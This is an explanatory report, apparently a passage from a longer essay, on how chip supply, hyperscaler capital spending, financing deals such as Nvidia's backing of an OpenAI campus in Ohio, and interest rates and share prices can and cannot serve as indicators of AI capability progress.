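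| Developer trains and tests a model | 4 to 12 months | The model's release |

The delay for machine orders comes from Sterling's January 2025 Reuters report on ASML. The three months for fitting out a building is an assumption in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Chinese data centre. The other delays are rough industry norms.

Added together, these delays mean that a chipmaking machine ordered today will contribute to a released model in roughly two to four years, and an accelerator that TSMC has just finished will do so in about 8 to 18 months. If the machine needs a new factory, building it adds another two to three years. Capability can improve sooner than new hardware arrives, because a developer with a better training method can use it next month on chips it already has.

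### Current readings

Orders for ASML's machines used to be the earliest regular figure in the chain, but they were erratic. They jumped from €2.6 billion to €7.1 billion between two consecutive quarters of 2024. In *ASML cautions against euphoria after solid quarter*, van Gerven (2025) reported the finance chief's warning that orders don't necessarily reflect business momentum. ASML stopped publishing them quarterly after 2025. ASML (2026) gave the last quarterly figure as €13.2 billion and the backlog at the end of 2025 as €38.8 billion, which is about 14 months of sales at the 2025 rate.

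Outsiders now have to rely more on ASML's sales, which come later, and on what its managers say about demand. Sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that the company's planned supply won't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). ASML also sold surprisingly many upgrades for installed machines, which can raise output sooner than new machines can.

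TSMC's revenue was NT$586.9 billion in October 2026, a monthly record and 59.7% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026). Apple buys heavily from TSMC before the iPhone's peak season, and 黃's *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (2026) attributes the jump to both iPhones and AI, so total revenue alone doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI. AI chips bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue, according to Morgan's *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (2026). At that share, a 10% rise in AI sales would increase total revenue by about 3.3%, as would a 5% rise in all other sales.

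Hon Hai's revenue has the same problem, because the company assembles iPhones as well as AI servers. It reported record revenue of NT$1.3 trillion for October, according to The Hill Ledger's *Hon Hai and TSMC post record monthly revenue* (2026).

TSMC's capital budget is a guide to chip demand further ahead. In July the company raised its plan for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion (Constantin, 2026, *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%*), and it kept the new range in October. An idle factory is extremely expensive, so TSMC has good reason to check what its customers tell it. The budget is therefore better evidence of future chip demand than the customers' own forecasts, though some of it pays for phone chips and for factories in the United States.

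Packaging is harder to follow because TSMC doesn't publish regular data on it. It was a serious bottleneck for AI chips in 2024, and TSMC said in 2025 that it was working to double packaging capacity that year. An outsider could see wafer output rise for months without knowing that processors were waiting to be packaged.

For memory, Soto and colleagues recommend Korean export prices, which the Bank of Korea publishes. Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and most of its HBM. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025, and in January 2026 South Korea's semiconductor exports were worth about twice as much as a year earlier. Memory makers responded by expanding, and they accounted for most of ASML's revenue in 2026, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. ASML's sales therefore now depend heavily on the memory shortage as well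 as on demand for processors.

Growth is much faster at the end of this chain than at the beginning. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Morgan reports that in January TSMC expected its AI sales to grow by 55% to 60% a year until 2030, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the rate was getting stronger. The computing power of all AI chips sold has been growing by about 150% a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

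Better chip designs account for part of the difference. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Chipmakers have also moved production from other products to AI. That can't continue indefinitely, because AI's share of TSMC's revenue can at most triple. Once that share stops rising, computing capacity will grow more slowly unless factories expand or chip designs improve faster. ASML's plans would be an early sign of whether growth will slow.

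### Does more computing power mean better models?

The best reason to expect a link is a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the average error, *N* the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. No model can get below an error of 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6*ND* calculations. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the error above this floor, if the developer divides the extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more text.

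So a developer who knows how much compute it will have can predict fairly well how its next model will score on this measure. Outsiders have a harder time, because the formula doesn't show which useful abilities a lower error will bring, and it covers only pretraining. Growth rates are a rougher test of the link between compute and capability.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
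| Compute used in leading training runs | 5× | Since 2020 |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Capacity added each quarter | 6× | 2023 |
| Capacity added each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| METR time horizon | 3.3× | Until mid-2024 |
| METR time horizon | 8× | Since mid-2024 |

The figures for training runs and the largest data centre are from Epoch AI. The growth of the world stock is from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The METR rows give METR's doubling times of seven and four months as yearly growth.

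Everything in the table grew quickly, as we would expect if chips drive capability. The changes in growth rates fit that view much less well. Growth in new capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, and within months capability began to improve faster.

New training methods and AI's growing contribution to AI research are a more likely cause of the acceleration than chip supply. Chip supply could still explain it if chips take time to affect released models. Chips sold during the surge of 2023 would have started to do so between late 2023 and the middle of 2025, and OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared in September 2024. But if this delay were the main reason, progress should have slowed again by 2026, as the weaker growth in chip sales in 2024 and 2025 began to affect new models. METR estimates that progress instead roughly doubled in speed after October 2025.

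Improved methods, known as algorithmic progress, weaken the link between chips and capability because they let developers do more with the same chips. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to 2.8 times as much compute each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in actual compute, it gives fourteenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Counting only chips would miss about two-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply. The data stop before reasoning models arrived, so the proportion may be larger now.

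Gains in running models are even bigger. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

Companies also divide their chips between developing models and serving users, and outsiders rarely see the split. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. A company's training capacity can shrink even as its total number of chips grows. For example, a company with one million chips might use 400,000 for training and 600,000 for serving users. If it doubled its total to two million while user demand tripled, serving would take 1.8 million chips and leave 200,000 for training, half as many as before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at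 nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, but that growth could reflect either model development or serving users.

The distinction between chips for training and chips for serving users matters less than it used to, because a reasoning model can solve harder problems if it gets more computing time per question. Chips bought to serve users can therefore make a finished model more capable.

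Those chips are also difficult to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, as a chip's peak number of low-precision calculations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator released in 2022. This measure leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which often determine how fast a model answers. On an Epoch AI index that includes them, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

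### DeepSeek's cheap models

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called V3 that scored about as well as leading American models on many benchmarks. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. V3 generally matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was released five months earlier and took about 11 times as many chip-hours to train.

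On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was built on V3 and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Many investors had concluded that if a strong model cost under $6 million, AI companies were buying far too many chips.

The cost figure was accurate for what it covered, but many people mistook it for the full cost of developing the model. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips, which at roughly $30,000 each would have come to about $60 million for that cluster alone. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion in total. American companies also spend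 only a small part of their research budgets on final training runs, so comparing $5.6 million with OpenAI's entire computing budget greatly exaggerated DeepSeek's advantage.

The remaining gain in efficiency was real but not sudden. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that month that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that the cost of a given level of performance had already been falling about fourfold a year. He ran a competing company and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but his rate is close to the one Ho and colleagues had published a year before. An investor who knew about algorithmic progress should have expected a model like V3 at about that time.

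Greater efficiency need not reduce demand for chips either. If each chip can do ten times as much work, the industry needs half as many chips when customers want five times as much work, but twice as many when they want 20 times as much. Nvidia's sales suggest that demand grew more than enough to offset the gain in efficiency. They rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before its shares fell to $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended nine months later. Nobody knows what sales would have been without DeepSeek, but Epoch AI's series on new computing capacity shows no significant break in growth since 2024.

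Nvidia's share price would have badly misled anyone using it to follow AI progress that week. The price fell because developers had just learned that they could get more capability from each chip. Chip sales would have been a safer guide, but they would not have reflected the efficiency gain at all.

DeepSeek's success also does little to show that chips don't matter. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on shipping advanced chips to China was.

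### Chinese models and Chinese computing power

China is the best current test of how far a developer can get with less hardware. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, published in May 2025, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year while the United States kept its lead in computing.

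The part about computing was right. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is set to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is Huawei's tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, though, Nvidia's chips should also get much more computing out of each gigabyte.

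Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, and Epoch AI has followed its construction through satellite images. To tell when a building starts operating, analysts look for moving fans in its cooling towers and, in one case, cars parked outside. The site's capacity grew from the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, which is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

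RAND's expectation about models was somewhat too optimistic, but the gap in models is far smaller than the gap in hardware. In October 2026 the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Horinger's capacity in August was about that of the world's largest data centre two years earlier.

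A rough calculation shows how much of this can be explained by algorithmic progress. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If capability depended only on compute, and leading training runs grew fivefold a year, China would be about 15 months behind. If effective compute grew fourteenfold a year, and both countries had access to the same methods, China would be about nine months behind. The second figure is much closer to the measured gap, but that gap is for cybersecurity alone, and the calculation uses each country's total compute rather than the size of its largest training run.

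Chinese developers may also make up some of the difference by training on the outputs of American models or by concentrating their chips on fewer projects. Others may have more domestic hardware than outsiders assume. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese AI chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

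China's smaller supply of computing power probably limits how widely it can deploy AI more than it limits the quality of its best model. A company can train one strong model with a modest share of a country's chips, but running AI agents for hundreds of millions of people takes far more. A chip count is therefore a better guide to how much AI work a country can do than to how capable its best system is.

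### How chip figures mislead

Orders exaggerate demand most when chips are scarce. A customer who needs 100 chips but expects to receive only half of any order will ask for 200. If supply then improves, the customer cancels the extra 100, and orders fall by half although nobody needs fewer chips. This is called double ordering. In AI it can happen without anyone padding an order, because three cloud companies competing to host the same developer may each reserve chips for a contract that only one of them will win.

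The telecom boom ended this way for Cisco, which sold internet networking equipment. Its customers had ordered more than they needed during a shortage, and in 2001 Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold stock and components.

TSMC's managers know the risk, and Morgan says the company questions its customers' customers as well as its customers. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer's forecast, but added, "You put all the truths together, it's not the truth." Requests to ASML for machines in 2029 and 2030 deserve similar caution, because a chipmaker that fears a long queue will want to join it early. Deliveries are more reliable than orders, and the best check is whether buyers have switched the chips on.

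Stockpiling produces real deliveries, so it is harder to detect. In the first half of 2024, Chinese buyers accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales, far above their usual share. ASML was partly catching up on old orders, but Chinese chipmakers also had reason to buy before export controls tightened. The controls already barred them from the most advanced machines. Much of that revenue therefore reflected trade policy more than AI. Sales may later fall for the same reason, once buyers have stockpiled enough machines.

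Smuggling mainly distorts comparisons between countries. If a trader ships an Nvidia chip to China through a third country, Nvidia still reports the sale, so estimates of the world total remain about right while China's share looks too small. Renting computing power abroad has the same effect and is legal. American export controls don't cap how much a Chinese customer can rent from a foreign data centre, and cloud companies don't publish the amount, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out. Smuggled memory is less likely to overturn Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

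Figures can also dip for reasons unrelated to demand. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, and Epoch AI suggests that signs of slower growth in computing capacity, which aren't statistically significant, may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the estimates come from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, so a new chip enters them only after some delay. An error in the latest year matters more than in most industries because, when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last two years account for 84% of all the capacity ever sold.

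Errors caused by price rises are the easiest of these to correct. If the value of a country's memory exports doubles while prices rise by 80%, the volume has grown by only 11%, because 2 divided by 1.8 is 1.11. The Bank of Korea publishes separate indexes for price and volume, so anyone can make this correction. Higher memory prices also make servers more expensive, so AI companies can report record spending on hardware in a quarter when they added less computing power than before.

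## Capital spending and market prices as measures of belief

Spending on chips and data centres is easier to track than the hardware itself, because listed companies report capital spending every quarter. But it is a less direct measure of AI capability than hardware is, since it depends on what executives expect AI to earn. The biggest spenders are the four main hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta.

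### Spending since 2022

| Year | Capital spending | Change from year before | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | ChatGPT appeared in November |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | GPT-4 appeared in March |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | First reasoning model appeared in September |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | METR time horizon reached almost five hours |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% | Best models neared the limit of METR's tasks |

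The totals up to 2025 come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Vanguard doesn't name the companies, but its figures are close to other counts for these four. For 2026, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) lists their plans as of October: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta.

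Even the totals for past years vary with how they are counted. A common figure for 2025 is about $410 billion, S&P Global (2026) used $379 billion, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* put the total at nearly half a trillion dollars by including Oracle. Companies also differ in whether they count finance leases, under which they get equipment now and pay over several years. A 5% or 10% difference between two articles may therefore reflect only different definitions.

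Capital spending fell slightly in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, so anyone who relied on it that year would have missed a major advance. Companies also need time to increase spending after they decide to do so. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Google declared an internal emergency after ChatGPT appeared but took more than a year to speed up its construction substantially.

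Spending and capability have both risen fast since then, but capability has accelerated far more. METR's time horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year until mid-2024 and eightfold a year afterwards, while annual growth in spending rose from 56% in 2024 to roughly 75%. One reason may be that the companies with the strongest models probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI points out. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of that computing power. If they come to use most of it, their growth will depend more directly on total spending, which should then be a better guide to capability.

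A pause in spending can also be misleading. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors that spending growth would slow. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. Platformonomics notes that Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time, which could explain much of the pause. An outsider who took the pause as a sign that AI was stalling would have been wrong, because reasoning models were speeding up progress at the time.

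### Analysts' forecasts of spending

Financial analysts have repeatedly underestimated this spending. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, they expected it to grow by about 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In August 2025, Wall Street expected the four companies to spend $350 billion that year and $402 billion in 2026, as Nguyen and Bary reported in *A $400 billion bonanza?*. The companies spent more in 2025 than analysts had predicted for 2026.

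Analysts' consensus forecast for 2026 capital spending rose to $527 billion by December 2025 and $622 billion by April, though these forecasts may not cover exactly the same companies. The hyperscalers' own plans were also too low. In January they totaled roughly $640 billion for the year, about $90 billion less than in October.

Unexpected spending is the most informative, because outsiders had already taken the rest into account. When a company raises its planned spending, this suggests that its managers have learnt something since the last plan. They may have seen better models or more orders from customers, or they may only be allowing for more expensive memory chips. In its latest revision, Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which is no evidence that it expects less from AI.

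Analysts still expect growth to stop soon. Vanguard's consensus forecast rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Given analysts' record, spending in 2028 could easily exceed the forecast. But if spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of what the United States now produces in a year. Growth will therefore slow at some point even if AI keeps improving, so outsiders should not treat a slowdown alone as evidence that progress has stopped.

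### What the totals include and leave out

Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, lorries and a satellite network. Only $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion it spent in 2025 went to Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, which many customers use for things other than AI. Alphabet's data centres run Search and YouTube as well as AI models. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of its spending is for AI, but Epoch AI found that IT equipment made up 57% and buildings 39% of the growth in the company's physical assets in the second half of 2025.

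Hyperscalers' capital spending understates investment in AI because they rent some of their data centres from others. They are renting more, and Soto and colleagues warn that the gap could grow. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana, for example, belongs to a separate company, of which Meta owns 20%. Meta has agreed to lease the $27 billion project and to guarantee the other investors' returns if it doesn't renew. It bears much of the risk it would if it had built the project itself, but it will record its payments as operating costs, not capital spending.

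Alphabet's commitments for future years are far larger than its spending this year. At the end of September it had promised to buy $924 billion of computing capacity, inventory, energy and other items, and had another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet started. Adding such commitments to the capital spending of all companies would count some data centres twice. If Microsoft builds a data centre and Anthropic rents it, the cost appears in Microsoft's capital spending and the rent in Anthropic's commitments.

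Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. It affects reported profits, which investors use to judge whether capital spending is paying off, but not the spending itself. Microsoft and Alphabet generally expect their servers to last six years. On that assumption, a company that buys $60 billion of servers reports a cost of $10 billion a year. If the servers are obsolete after three years, the true cost is $20 billion a year, and the company has been overstating its profits. Microsoft is extending the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, according to BTW Media, which would cut the reported cost of a $15 billion building from $1 billion a year to $600 million.

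The lifespan of servers also affects how much new capacity a budget buys. If spending grows by 70% a year and prices stay the same, replacing servers bought six years earlier takes about 4% of this year's budget. If servers last only three years, replacements take about 20%. Once growth stops, replacements could take nearly the whole budget, so a company could keep spending at a record level and add hardly any servers.

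The hyperscalers are also running out of their own cash. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle had grown by about 70% a year since early 2023, while cash from their operations had grown by only 23% a year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. If they borrow to cover the difference, the extra spending is weaker evidence of their expectations than spending from profits was.

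### From announcement to working computers

An announced data centre may be years from running, or may never open. The company's commitment usually becomes firmer in steps.

| Step | What it commits a company to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Almost nothing | Stargate's $500 billion, January 2025 |
| Letter of intent | Usually only further talks | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, September 2025 |
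| Cancellable contract | Payment until it cancels, perhaps with a fee | About $189 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts |
| Binding contract | Payment whether or not it uses the computers | About $441 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts |
| Construction | Money that it can't fully recover | Most of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in September 2025 |
| Powered site | Electricity and other running costs | The first part of the Abilene site, by September 2025 |

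In January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that they didn't have the money. Builders had already started work in Abilene in 2024, and by September 2025 OpenAI was running its first workloads there. But the Abilene site was to have only about 1.2 of the planned 10 gigawatts of capacity when complete. Musk was wrong to imply that nothing would be built, but the $500 billion was a poor measure of what existed.

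Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI is an even clearer warning. In September 2025, the companies announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion as the systems came into use (Lichtenberg, 2025). Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news. In its next quarterly filing, Nvidia gave "no assurance" that the investment would happen (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026). Later that month, the companies replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares (eWeek, 2026).

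The announced sum fell by 70% within five months, while METR's time horizon for the best model rose from about two hours to about 12. The plan's collapse was no better a guide to AI capability than its announcement. Huang had reportedly criticised OpenAI's business discipline in private and worried about its competitors. Those concerns are more about OpenAI's prospects as a company than about the progress of AI.

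Anthropic's prospectus lists seven computing agreements worth $630 billion in total, 70% of which is non-cancellable, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic must therefore pay $441 billion even if it doesn't use the computers. This makes the contracts better evidence of what Anthropic expects than any interview with its executives.

The $441 billion is still weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its public share sale, which raised about $81 billion. The binding contracts are worth more than twice the combined amount, so Anthropic can honour them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money. If neither happens, its suppliers and lenders will bear much of the loss.

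A binding contract doesn't guarantee that the computers will arrive on time. The customer has promised to pay for capacity, but the supplier may still be waiting for a grid connection or a shipment of chips.

### Checking what companies have built

Satellite images let outsiders check data centre construction without relying on the company's own account. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre limits how much computing it can support. Suppose an analyst counts 150 cooling units, each able to remove 2 megawatts of heat, and assumes that a sixth of them are spares. The site can then support about 250 megawatts of computing. If each AI chip and its share of the other equipment uses 2 kilowatts, that is enough for 125,000 chips. These figures are invented, but analysts at Epoch AI use similar reasoning and check the results against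 permits and company statements.

Permits are useful because companies have to file for them before they build or run certain equipment. A building permit may give a floor area and an expected completion date, and an air-quality permit may list the generators on the site. But permits can understate what is there. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, photographed 35 gas turbines from the air at the Memphis data centre of Musk's company xAI. The company had applied for a permit for 15. Heat images suggested that nearly all 35 were running.

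Neither source can show which chips are inside or what they are doing. A company might use a powered building to train its next model, to serve customers or to run an ordinary website. Company statements can be just as vague. Microsoft said it had added 31 data centres and a gigawatt of capacity in one quarter, but BTW Media notes that it didn't attribute the whole gigawatt to those sites.

National statistics are a slower check on the industry as a whole. Soto and colleagues suggest comparing capital spending with the US Census Bureau's figures for data-centre construction. If spending keeps rising while construction starts level off, supply problems may be holding builders back, or companies may be shifting money towards software and running costs. Companies would be unlikely to mention such a gap in their press releases.

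### A circular deal in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to support a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, with as much as $105 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). OpenAI will lease the campus and is a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, describes the terms under discussion a few days earlier. If the project goes ahead on roughly those terms, it will work like this:

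1. SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank, develops the site, and OpenAI leases up to about 8 gigawatts of capacity there.
2. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so Nvidia guarantees some of the project's financing. Lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's.
3. SB Energy uses the loans to build the campus, whose first 800 megawatts should be ready by 2028.
4. OpenAI buys Nvidia chips to fill it, and Nvidia helps arrange the finance, which could reach $350 billion if the campus grows to 10 gigawatts.
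5. Nvidia records the chips as sales.
6. OpenAI pays its rent and debts with money from customers or from its investors, who include Nvidia and SoftBank.

OpenAI's lease, SB Energy's construction, the lenders' loans and Nvidia's sales all depend on OpenAI's customers eventually paying enough, or on Nvidia paying if they don't, so they are not four separate signs of confidence in AI. The interest rate on the loans is also less informative than usual, because it mostly reflects how safe lenders think Nvidia is.

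Nvidia's willingness to take this risk is some evidence that it believes in OpenAI, but profitable suppliers don't need much confidence to finance a customer. Suppose a supplier spends $30 billion making chips and sells them for $100 billion, lending the buyer $60 billion of the price. If the buyer never repays the loan, the supplier has still received $40 billion and made a $10 billion profit. It would lose out only if it could have sold the chips to a more reliable buyer. It usually could when chips are scarce, so lending to a weak customer during a shortage is stronger evidence of belief than lending during a glut.

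Investors limited the Ohio deal. In July, Nvidia discussed a guarantee of $250 billion, and its shares fell 5% when the news came out. By mid-August the proposed guarantee was below $120 billion, although Dina notes that nothing about the campus had changed.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned on 26 November that the financing of AI was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. It put their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Many of those commitments are guarantees or leases through separate companies like the one that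 owns Hyperion, which makes it hard to tell who would lose money if AI earned less than investors expect.

The Bank was not predicting that AI progress would stall. It said in the same report that the most advanced models had continued to grow more capable since July. A financial crisis could cut spending on data centres while models were still improving, and having fewer new chips would affect capability only later.

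### What interest rates should show

Interest rates can measure the expectations of investors in general, including those with no stake in AI companies. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued for watching them in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expected this, borrowers would have to offer a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate to attract savings.

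A standard equation, known as the Ramsey rule, describes the effect:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as a threshold for transformative AI, would give a rate of 31%. They point out that an expected catastrophe should also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save.

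Long-term real rates were nowhere near that high in early 2023, and Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. But a small chance of it would raise rates by less. A bond that pays out in *T* years is worth almost nothing to its owner if everyone is by then enormously rich or dead. If the chance of either is *p*, the bond's price falls by about that fraction, and its yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*. For a 30-year bond, a 20% chance adds only 0.7 percentage points and a 50% chance adds 2.3. Worries about inflation or government debt can easily move yields by 0.7 points, so investors could take transformative AI quite seriously without bond yields clearly showing it.

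Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues argue that anyone who expects transformative AI sooner than the market does could profit, for example by betting that long-term bonds will fall in price. But a trader who bets ten years too early may run out of money before prices move, and one who correctly predicts human extinction could not collect the profit. Interest rates could therefore stay too low for a long time even if some people knew they were too low. The Ramsey rule also assumes that everyone's consumption grows together, but the gains from AI might go mainly to people who own shares in AI companies. Everyone else would then have less reason to stop saving, and might save more for fear of losing their jobs.

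In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked government bonds and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. In their economic model, the fall means that investors became less optimistic about growth, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or enormous wealth were less likely.

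Both explanations are possible even though the models were impressive, because investors may have expected more. But the sample covers only two years of releases, and other news can move bond yields in the same weeks. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when frightened investors were buying government bonds, which pushed yields down. Andrews and Farboodi's finding is decent evidence that bond investors did not treat new models as signs of explosive growth, but weaker evidence that the models made them more pessimistic. Either way, yields would have been a poor guide to capability, which rose steeply over those two years.

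Government bond yields have since risen, and by November 2026 they were near their highest in almost two decades in several rich countries. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be contributing to higher real interest rates worldwide, because companies that build data centres compete with other borrowers for capital. This competition would raise rates even if households didn't expect to become much richer, so the effect reflects the scale of construction and adds little to the evidence from capital spending. The Bank also attributes higher yields to higher energy prices and to worries about public debt in some countries, neither of which has much to do with AI.

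### What share prices mix together

A share is a claim on one company's future profits, so its price depends on how good AI will be, how much of the benefit the company will keep, and the interest rate investors use to value future profits. In a simple formula, a share is worth its yearly profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate of profits. A company with a profit of $1 a share, a required return of 7% and growth of 3% is worth $25 a share. If AI raised growth to 5% but also raised the required return to 10%, the share price would fall to $20. Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices partly because faster growth pushes interest rates up but has an uncertain effect on share prices.

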